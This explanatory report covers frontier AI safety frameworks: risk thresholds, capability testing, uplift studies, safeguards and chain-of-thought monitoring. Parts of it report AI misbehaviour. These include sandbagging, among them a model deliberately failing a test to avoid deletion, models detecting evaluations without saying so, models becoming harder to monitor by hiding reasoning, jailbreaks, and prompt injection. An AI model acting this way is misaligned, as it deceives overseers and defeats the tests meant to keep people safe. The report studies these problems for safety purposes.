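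"Limited expertise" is also vague. OpenAI's threshold for novices covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's covers people with a basic education in science or engineering. Microsoft describes people with such an education as "medium-skilled" and has a separate category for low-skilled people. The companies also measure uplift from different starting points, including 2021, 2023 and the present. Two of them could therefore test the same model correctly and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

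Members agree less about experts. Several frameworks cover whether a model could help highly trained scientists create a new and more dangerous weapon, but the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on low-skilled users. Focusing on novices makes sense if the main danger is a large increase in the number of people capable of an attack. But it could miss a model that barely helps beginners yet gives a skilled team the one thing it lacks.

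### Cyber: two questions and a moving target

The Forum's February 2026 report on cyber threats was its first technical report on a single domain. It found that frameworks usually cover whether a model can significantly help people with little security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. Automation matters because an AI system could attack many targets at once and would not need to rest.

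Nearly every company also treats a model's ability to find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) as an important sign of danger. Several ask whether a model can defeat well-protected systems, but experts have not agreed on what counts as good protection, and the standard changes as defenders improve. A model that seems exceptional when a company writes its threshold may be an ordinary security tool a year later.

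The ability to find security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, because a security team has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A company therefore has to ask whether attackers would gain more than defenders, rather than treat this ability alone as a reason not to release a model. Some frameworks take this into account, but the Frontier Model Forum does not offer a way to measure which side gains more.

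The Forum also says that frameworks generally lack thresholds for well-resourced professional groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's "critical" level is an exception. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The smaller gain is plausible, since experts already have many of the skills a model could provide. But a group that is already close to carrying out a catastrophic attack needs only a little help to complete it. The Forum also leaves open how to count a model that gives a small advantage to thousands of novices, none of whom could do great damage alone.

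### Nuclear security: no threshold yet

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) came out of workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Participants discussed civilian nuclear sites rather than weapons design, which would have required classified information. The nuclear experts were most concerned about theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that could cause a major release of radiation.

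They thought AI was more likely to make existing threats worse than to create new ones. Nuclear sites have several layers of physical and digital protection that an attacker still has to get past. But this protection depends partly on information being scattered and hard to find, and AI is good at bringing public information together.

The Forum says it is hard to set a meaningful threshold for nuclear risks because AI companies cannot see much of the secret information about sites' defences and weaknesses. They therefore struggle to design realistic tests. In addition, an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not a lack of knowledge. There may therefore be no single ability that a company could test for and use as a threshold. The VCDNP concluded that the nuclear security community will have to do most of the work of reducing these risks.

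This is a persuasive reason for leaving the threshold open. It also means that "consensus on CBRN" overstates what the Forum has achieved, because it has published a detailed shared threshold only for biological weapons, not for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

### Why there is no number

None of these papers includes a numerical limit on risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four ways to set a threshold: by the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, the harmful outcomes it might enable, or the risk itself, expressed as the probability and size of a harm. The Forum accepts that a risk threshold would be the most direct, but most companies use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better indicator of danger than computing power.

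Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, using long records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Forum says that AI developers lack such records, may face new kinds of failure, and cannot easily model how people will use the technology. Aviation safety also deals mostly with accidents, while a frontier framework has to consider people who want to cause harm and will look for ways around every safeguard.

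These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate of the chance that Heron will cause 1,000 deaths, but companies can still agree that 1,000 deaths is an outcome to avoid and say roughly what chance of it would be too high. Choosing a limit is different from measuring whether a model stays under it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses particular hazards.

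Another reason the Frontier Model Forum does not choose a limit is that, in its view, the acceptable level of risk, and how to weigh it against the benefits of AI, depends on society's values. It says companies can be open about their own thresholds and decisions, but the final answer needs public debate, a wide range of participants and suitable forms of government. The Forum took the same position in its cyber report eight months later.

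Whenever the six companies judge that a model is safe enough to release, they are in practice deciding how much danger everyone else should accept. It would indeed be strange for them to decide this privately, but if they leave the question to the public, they will still be making the decision and it will be harder to see. A public debate would also be easier to hold if the members published a provisional figure for people to criticise.

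The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The first of the ten gaps it found in the UK's approach was the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Microsoft, a member of the Forum, has gone further than the Forum's position. In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, released in December 2026, the company called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and a discussion of whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. Even with such a ban, governments and companies would still have to decide how much risk to accept from everything that remained legal.

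## How the shared reports say dangerous abilities should be tested

A threshold is only useful if a company can tell whether its model has crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes three ways to check. A company can compare the model with an earlier one, test it on the steps where attackers usually fail, or simulate a whole threat scenario. The Forum describes these as its members' practice at the time, and accepts any other method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety.

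### Comparing a model with an earlier one

The method that needs the fewest resources is a relative capability assessment. The company runs the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, on a new model and one it has already assessed, then compares the scores. In biology it might use LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. General tests of science and reasoning are also useful because they can reveal a jump in ability that specialised tests miss. Most of this work is automatic and takes days.

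A company can use the comparison to clear a new model in two ways. The new model may score below an older model that the company judged safe without safeguards, or it may match an older model that the company made safe with particular safeguards, as long as it gets similar safeguards. Both rely on the company's earlier judgement, so a mistake about the older model carries over to the new one.

Benchmarks can also hide real progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test that asked for one correct answer from a list, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. When SecureBio asked both models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached a ceiling.

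Other errors are harder to see in a score. A model may have been trained on the test questions, or it may refuse questions it could answer. A new skill, such as operating a computer, may help an attacker without raising any benchmark result, so experts have to assess it separately. If a model seems far from a threshold, the company may accept a modest rise in scores without deeper tests. Because benchmarks can miss an unexpected jump in ability, the Forum says developers may also set in advance an increase, or a period of time, that triggers a fuller assessment.

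### Testing for bottlenecks

A bottleneck assessment starts from the list of obstacles that threat modelling produces. For each obstacle, the company needs both a task that stands in for it and a reference score, often from human experts. The company may use benchmarks, red teaming or small trials with people.

A test should match the obstacle that a model might help an attacker overcome. The Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological tests in December 2024 that separates four things a test can measure: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate research or weapons development. A model could do well on general knowledge and still be little use to an attacker. In its biosafety brief, the Forum adds that benchmarks suit questions about what a model knows or can do alone, while red teaming by biosafety experts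 suits questions about whether it can generate or judge ideas for a weapon. A company needs an uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without the model, to learn whether the model can help a novice get past a problem in the laboratory.

Testers often assess cyber threats with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Cyber ranges are more realistic because they imitate whole networks. The Frontier Model Forum says both methods have gaps. Some capture-the-flag solutions are public, so a model may have learned them in training, and cyber ranges may have no active defenders.

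If the model lacks an ability that attackers need, the company can conclude that this obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. Human expertise is a natural benchmark, because a novice who performs far below an expert even with the model's help has probably not overcome the obstacle. For a model near a threshold, the tests take a few days to a couple of weeks.

The conclusion fails if the experts picked the wrong obstacle. It can also fail if an attacker combines two models with complementary strengths or uses tools that appear after the test. A more serious problem is that models have scored above the threshold. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Such a score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, but the company can no longer use the test to show that it is safe.

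### Simulating a threat from start to finish

In a threat simulation, people or AI agents attempt a harmless version of a large part of an attack. Biology novices might try a series of laboratory tasks, or a model might search for unknown flaws in test software and exploit them without human guidance.

This is the most direct evidence available. It can show that a model with excellent benchmark scores is ineffective in realistic conditions or adds only a little risk. To estimate the real danger from this result, a company would also have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. The Frontier Model Forum says there is no agreed method for this.

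Simulations can overstate the risk because participants get a laboratory, materials and a clearly defined goal, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange. They can also miss an effect that a slightly different task or a larger group might reveal. Simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically, to assess the risk from a generation of models, instead of before every release.

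### From the cheap test to the expensive one

Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, shows how the methods fit together. Before training starts, its developer expects it to be the company's most capable model, so it qualifies for testing. Developers usually skip these assessments for models that will clearly stay well below the frontier. Heron then scores well above its predecessor in biology, so comparing the two models cannot rule out dangerous abilities in that area.

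The company next tests Heron on the bottlenecks experts identified. If Heron consistently fails at something a novice could not do without, the assessment can stop there. If it gets past every bottleneck, the company can add safeguards as a precaution, run a simulation, or do both. In practice, companies may run the tests in parallel or in another order.

This is a sensible way to use limited time, but the Forum acknowledges that it gives no detailed guidance on when an ability becomes worrying enough to require safeguards. In both biology and cyber security, it advises companies to weigh several kinds of evidence and says it remains unclear which combination is enough.

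### What an uplift study can show

Suppose Heron's developer gives novices a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. The developer randomly splits them into two groups, one that can use Heron and the internet and one that can use only the internet. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| People per group | Succeed without Heron | Succeed with Heron | Difference | 95% interval |
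|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 9 (45%) | 25 points | About −3 to 53 |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 45 (45%) | 25 points | About 12 to 38 |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 22 (22%) | 2 points | About −9 to 13 |

The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data. If the success rates are p without the model and q with it, and each group has n people, a common approximation is:

(q − p) ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

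Because n is inside the square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people.

In the study with 20 people per group, more than twice as many succeeded with Heron as without it, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the company cannot conclude that Heron helps. The data are also consistent with an increase of 50 percentage points, so it cannot conclude that Heron is harmless either. Reporting "we found no statistically significant uplift" would be true but very misleading.

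With 100 people per group and the same success rates, the company can conclude that Heron helps, probably by between 12 and 38 percentage points. Heron would therefore exceed a limit of 10 points, but the company couldn't tell whether it exceeds a limit of 25, which falls inside that range. If the company hadn't defined "significant" uplift before the study, it would be choosing its limit after seeing the result.

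To clear a model, the company should look at the top of the interval. In the last row, Heron barely seems to help, and the company could reasonably say that Heron adds less than 15 points, but not that it adds less than 10.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. The Forum helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers, while the other had the internet but no AI.

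Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, they call the trial underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect reliably.

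The result is more informative in percentage points, where the formula above gives an interval of about −9 to 6, although the formula is rough when so few people succeed. Mid-2025 models are therefore very unlikely to have enabled an extra 20 novices in 100 to finish the work in eight weeks, though they could still have doubled a small chance of success.

Partial results favoured AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found substantial uplift across eight sets of problems. The two studies suggest that models helped novices more with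 computer-based tasks than with laboratory work, a difference that a benchmark alone would not show.

The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out during it. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run such a trial before each release. In METR's post, a researcher who worked on the trial proposes running one about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still reliable. Between trials, the public might face a higher risk for several months. That may be tolerable for an online service whose safeguards the company can tighten later, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

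### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test shows only what the testers can get out of a model. The ordinary version of Heron might refuse a question that a version without restrictions would answer well. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes testing versions that refuse less, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject. Testers also try different prompts, connect the model to tools and give it more time to reason. This work is called elicitation.

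The Forum advises matching the testing effort to what likely attackers could realistically achieve. A well-resourced group might be able to strip out a model's restrictions, while an amateur would rely on published tricks. The Forum advises adding a margin because users find better techniques after release. A company can also give its results an expiry date and repeat the tests later.

When a model fails, testers have to work out why. A lack of understanding is a real barrier, but an attacker would easily fix a badly worded prompt or a broken tool. People in uplift studies can also fail for fixable reasons. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

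Companies' test results are also hard to compare because they elicit their models' abilities in different ways. In cyber tests, developers give their agents different tools and instructions, so a higher score may reflect a better set-up rather than a more dangerous model. An industry body could usefully produce a common test procedure.

### When to test and who should do it

Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to a model, so a company can test for it close to release. Other dangers begin earlier, because a model that takes unexpected actions or deceives its testers could cause harm inside the company, and a thief could steal the weights before training ends. Large increases in ability also call for earlier tests than small, planned increases do.

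For this reason, some developers monitor easily measured indicators during training, such as benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A sudden improvement may justify fuller tests and tighter security. An unexpected decline also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. But companies cannot yet reliably predict a finished model's abilities from an unfinished version, so early tests don't replace later ones. For cyber threats, the Frontier Model Forum describes testing before the company adds safety measures, after it adds them, and as close to release as possible.

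Most developers separate the people who assess a model from those who build it, and some also appoint reviewers to challenge the methods. The final decision typically belongs to a designated person or group who can stop a release or halt training and who is formally responsible for the remaining risk. These arrangements give testers some protection from project deadlines, but the testers aren't independent because everyone involved still works for the company that wants to release the model. This is one reason to bring in outside assessors.

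Companies can also write down their methods and scoring rules before testing starts, which makes it harder to change the pass mark afterwards. The Forum says this is sometimes undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only after it has started. That is a good reason to let them change the plan, but they could still record the original and explain the change.

### What to publish and what to keep private

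Outsiders cannot judge a test without details, but some details could help an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) tries to resolve this by sorting information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, a sample question, main results, limitations |
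| 2 | Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods, how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

The tiers build on the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024), which suggested publishing some test questions and hiding the rest. That lets experts judge a test's quality without giving future models the answers.

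Test results can change which tier information belongs in. If a company finds that its model has crossed a threshold, it may publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability. They have a good case, because such a claim can justify releasing the model with fewer safeguards, and others can check the claim only if they know how the company tested the model.

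The experts also disagreed about elicitation. Many wanted companies to publish their techniques, but there was no consensus, so the details went into the second tier. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability or because it was poorly tested. The Forum also favoured sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only with trusted experts, or keeping them private. Yet Hong and colleagues published extensive details of their trial after an advisory board had considered the risks, so careful researchers can evidently publish more than the Forum generally favours.

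### What companies published in practice

Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write, to check how much companies disclose. STREAM lists the information outsiders need to assess a company's chemical and biological benchmarks. They applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, soon after the Forum's advice on reporting.

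Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and fully met 8 of those. Individual tests met a much smaller share. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. For o3, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, although the companies had helped develop the Forum's advice to publish one with any hazardous details removed. None fully described its elicitation either, but the Forum had not asked companies to do so publicly. Nor did any report specify what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

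Missing information can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison with experts is much more relevant to whether the model could help a novice.

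These findings cover benchmarks in three reports from one spring, before STREAM existed, so they may not describe later reports. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, and thought reporting was improving.

### Testing in languages other than English

Most tests of CBRN and cyber abilities are in English, but attackers may not use English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) warns that safeguards can weaken in other languages, and that English tests may understate what a model knows when the relevant technical literature is in another language. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

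Translating an English test is not enough, because translation can change a question's difficulty or meaning, and a test built in English may miss dangers specific to another country. The Forum recommends using native speakers who are also experts in the risk, though few people have both qualifications. Export controls may further limit who can see the questions.

An uplift study also needs a baseline in the right language. Suppose Heron gives equally good answers in English and Telugu, but a novice finds far less with a Telugu web search than with an English one. Heron then helps someone who reads only Telugu more than it helps someone who reads English. A company that measured uplift only in English would underestimate the effect for Telugu-only readers, although attackers who read both languages could already use English sources.

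Since nobody can test every language in depth, the Frontier Model Forum proposes full tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum level of safety for those with little data. Priorities would depend on the number of speakers, the threats in a region and other factors. Tests of whether attackers can bypass safeguards should cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

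Automatic grading is another weak point. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led joint tests with several other governments, using more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. AI graders disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum advises checking automatic graders separately in each language and reporting results by language instead of as a single average. Much of this advice has yet to be put into practice, since existing multilingual tests concentrate on harms such as hate speech and rarely cover weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

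### Models that recognise a test

All these methods become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. In April 2025 the Forum said that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on its own initiative, did not yet appear to be a significant risk. Some developers were nevertheless starting to look for it by cross-checking answers and examining models' reasoning.

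Models now often recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. IAPS also describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests before release, reports that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

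A model can suspect that a virology question comes from a benchmark and still answer as well as it can. But a company that clears a model because it failed a test needs to know that the model tried and lacked the ability. If models rarely mention their suspicions, reading their reasoning will miss many of the cases that matter. Comparing several tests of the same ability, some of them resembling ordinary use, would be a better check. A long uplift trial may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because its users have real problems at a laboratory bench, but companies can't run one before every release.

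## Which safeguards the shared reports describe and how they are checked

When tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or cannot rule it out, the developer needs safeguards strong enough to meet its deployment threshold. *Frontier Mitigations*, a June 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, sorts these safeguards into five types. A company can limit what a model knows, train how it behaves, detect and stop misuse, control access, and help the rest of society defend itself. The report covers safeguards that Forum members were using or researching at the time.

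GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an independent survey from August 2026, also covers the Forum's first four families of safeguards, under slightly different names. Its fifth practice is testing before release, while the Forum's is help for society.

### Limiting what a model knows

The main method here is data filtering, in which the company searches its training data for documents that could teach dangerous skills and removes them before training. A keyword search can pick out suspicious documents with little computation, and a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text) can then identify which ones to remove.

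The Forum admits that much of this knowledge has good uses. Facts about pathogens help people make vaccines, so removing all of them would make a model far less useful to scientists. A model may also work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts. And the removed knowledge can return if someone trains the model further or supplies the information while using it. For reasons like these, developers in 2025 relied more on safeguards they apply after training.

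Part of this was out of date six weeks later, when O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, and the resulting models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and no defence in the study withstood every attack.

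The Forum's warning about retraining was therefore too pessimistic about filtering, at least in small models. The models tested had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive. Developers of specialised biological models already depend on filtering, but it was not known whether its effects last as well in those models when *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) set out to test this. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described methods of limiting knowledge relevant to cyber threats as largely experimental.

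### Training how a model behaves

In refusal training, developers show the model examples of good answers, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. They then reward it for responses that people or other AI systems rate highly. For subjects with both good and bad uses, a refinement of this training teaches the model to give only the safe part of an answer. For example, the model might explain how a kind of cyberattack works so that a defender can recognise it, but leave out the steps for carrying it out.

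According to the Frontier Model Forum, this training changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A small amount of harmful retraining can undo it, and some users find wording that gets past it. If developers respond by making the model stricter, it may refuse ordinary medical questions. A model may also learn a different goal from the one its developers intended and behave well only while that earns a reward. The Forum says the field has no reliable way to measure how well such training has worked.

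### Detecting and stopping misuse

A company can run a classifier on each request and answer to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a chosen cut-off, the system can block the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a person for review. In severe cases the company may contact the police. Some developers also use linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its words. Probes are fast and need little computing power, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model.

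The Forum acknowledges a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, the hypothetical Heron receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. In total, it flags about 5,095 requests, 98% of which are harmless. Blocking them all would annoy thousands of legitimate users, while having staff read them all would be slow and intrude on people's privacy.

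Screening is harder in cyber security because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question. The Frontier Model Forum says effective screening often depends on who is asking and what system they are asking about.

### Controlling access

In a staged release, Heron's developer would first offer the model to a few vetted users under close monitoring. It would then open it to business customers, researchers and finally the public, fixing problems along the way. The company could also give a less restricted version to some people, such as verified scientists working on vaccines.

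By February 2026 some developers were piloting programmes that gave cyber defenders access to stronger capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum noted that it is hard to decide whom to trust, and that small organisations might lose access because they lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Identity checks also take users' time and reduce their privacy, and misuse becomes harder to monitor as more people get access.

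This family also includes limits on the model itself. A company can run Heron in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks, so that the model can do less damage if it acts against its developer's wishes.

### Helping society defend itself

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. AI developers can help by building better screening tools and by passing on what they learn about misuse through the exchange of threat information. Screening happens before a design on a computer becomes physical material, so it can stop an attacker whichever AI model they used.

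However, AI developers do not control these defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) notes that the law did not require DNA screening and that some suppliers did not do it. The Forum also says these defences may matter more over time because, as training gets cheaper, other developers may build equally capable models without safeguards. Heron's filters would not prevent misuse of those models.

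The same brief lists the safeguards against biological misuse that the members' own frameworks mentioned. The last column below is inferred from how each safeguard works.

| Family | Example | Members' frameworks, July 2025 | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting knowledge | Data filtering | Some | Remains, though users can supply information |
| Training behaviour | Refusal training | All six | Users can train it away |
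| Detecting misuse | Automated checks on requests and answers | All six | Works only if the user runs it |
| Controlling access | Staged release | Some | Ends when the weights become public |
| Helping society | DNA screening | No count given | Unaffected |

The two safeguards that all six companies shared are thus among those that depend most on keeping control of the model's weights.

### Why layers can fail together

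Since every safeguard has gaps, the Forum recommends several layers. A second layer helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

Here is an example with invented numbers. People send Heron 1,000 harmful requests. The first layer misses 5% of them, or 50. The second layer, tested alone, misses 10%. The number that get past both is:

1,000 × (share the first layer misses) × (share of those that the second layer also misses)

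| What the second layer does with the 50 | Calculation | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, so the misses are independent | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 5 |
| Misses half | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.50 | 25 |
| Misses all of them | 1,000 × 0.05 × 1.00 | 50 |

In the last row, the second layer adds nothing. This is why the Frontier Model Forum wants layers with "uncorrelated failure modes." Two classifiers trained on the same examples probably miss some of the same cases. A classifier and an identity check have less in common, so they are more likely to fail on different occasions.

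Testing the two layers separately would give the same results, 5% and 10%, in all three rows. To find out which row describes Heron, its developer has to test the second layer on the requests that the first one missed.

In the best row, 5 in 1,000 requests get a harmful answer. At that rate, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one, if the attempts were independent and nobody stepped in. Spotting a suspicious pattern and closing the account may therefore matter more than making the filter slightly better. However, one harmful answer is far from enough for a successful attack, especially if the attacker still needs a laboratory.

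### How companies check their safeguards

Developers can start by testing each safeguard alone. For a classifier, they measure recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. For cyber threats, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing with a mix of requests that a model should refuse, answer cautiously, or answer in full. With this mix, a model that refused everything would also fail the test.

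Developers then test the safeguards together. A company's own staff know the system well but may have the same blind spots as its designers, so some companies also bring in external testers or pay people who report weaknesses. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. This makes the test harder to pass, but a test that is too hard is better than one that is too easy.

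*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time government testers at AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is an improvement of roughly 40 times. The testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried, and a delay of several hours would discourage a casual user but not a determined group.

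Testing continues after release because attackers learn. Companies can track how well their detection systems perform and how sophisticated attacks on them become. They also need a way to tell minor failures from serious ones. In November 2026 the Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this to CVSS, the scale security specialists use to rate software flaws.

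The Frontier Model Forum describes estimating residual risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards in place, by combining these test results with expert estimates of how many people might attempt an attack, what resources they have and how long they would persist. Analysts compare the result with the risk from an unprotected model, then vary one assumption at a time to see which changes the estimate most. For Heron, the estimate might hardly change if the classifier missed 4% of harmful requests instead of 5%, but double if twice as many people attempted an attack. Work on the classifier would then do little to settle how much risk remains. In 2025, only some developers and outside researchers had begun to build such risk models.

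Some developers also set out their reasoning in a safety case, a kind of written argument borrowed from other industries. It states a claim, such as "Heron's safeguards keep the risk from novices acceptably low," and links it to the supporting evidence and assumptions. Anthropic published a report of this kind for Claude 4, explaining its safeguards, why it considered the remaining risk low enough and what it had to keep doing to keep the risk that low. The last part is especially useful because it shows which changes should make the company reconsider its conclusion. A safety case can still be wrong, but because the reasoning is written out, critics can identify the step that fails.

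### Reading a model's reasoning

The most advanced models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read it and may catch a harmful plan before the model acts. The 2025 report treated this as a promising direction for research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) went further and recommended four norms to its industry:

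- develop standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, and publish the results as appropriate
- avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", since a model might then learn to hide its real thinking
- prefer designs in which a model has to write down long reasoning, until researchers can learn as much from its internal activity
- use the test results in decisions about how to build models

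OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. But the Forum called the method fragile and said it was "not a silver bullet." It works best for harms that require complex reasoning, because a model can do simpler things without writing out its reasoning.

By December 2026 more tasks fell into that simpler group. The January brief had relied on standard models being unable to reason at length without writing, which the Forum expected to remain true for the near future. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

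Another reassuring result has weakened. OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and so might be unable to hide things from a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reported that in AISI's later tests, recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI still considers monitoring useful but warns that models are becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that warning, that some of the decline was "faster than we anticipated."

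The Forum's norms were meant to slow this decline, but each allows exceptions. Two apply only "all else equal," and the Forum says other considerations may override several of its recommendations. In September 2026, *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. If that is right, a Forum member was considering the kind of change the brief had warned about seven months earlier, and could have made it without contradicting the brief's wording.

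Members have also been slow to publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four indicators that developers should disclose and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one. The Forum does not recommend publishing the reasoning itself, because companies might then feel pressure to tidy it up. This worry is sensible but applies much less to giving outside assessors private access, which the conference paper also recommends.

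### Security for AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks for someone, such as sorting email or writing and running code. The safeguards above mostly deal with users who want to cause harm. With an agent, the user may mean no harm, but a stranger may hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An agent may also misunderstand its task and do damage with no attacker involved.

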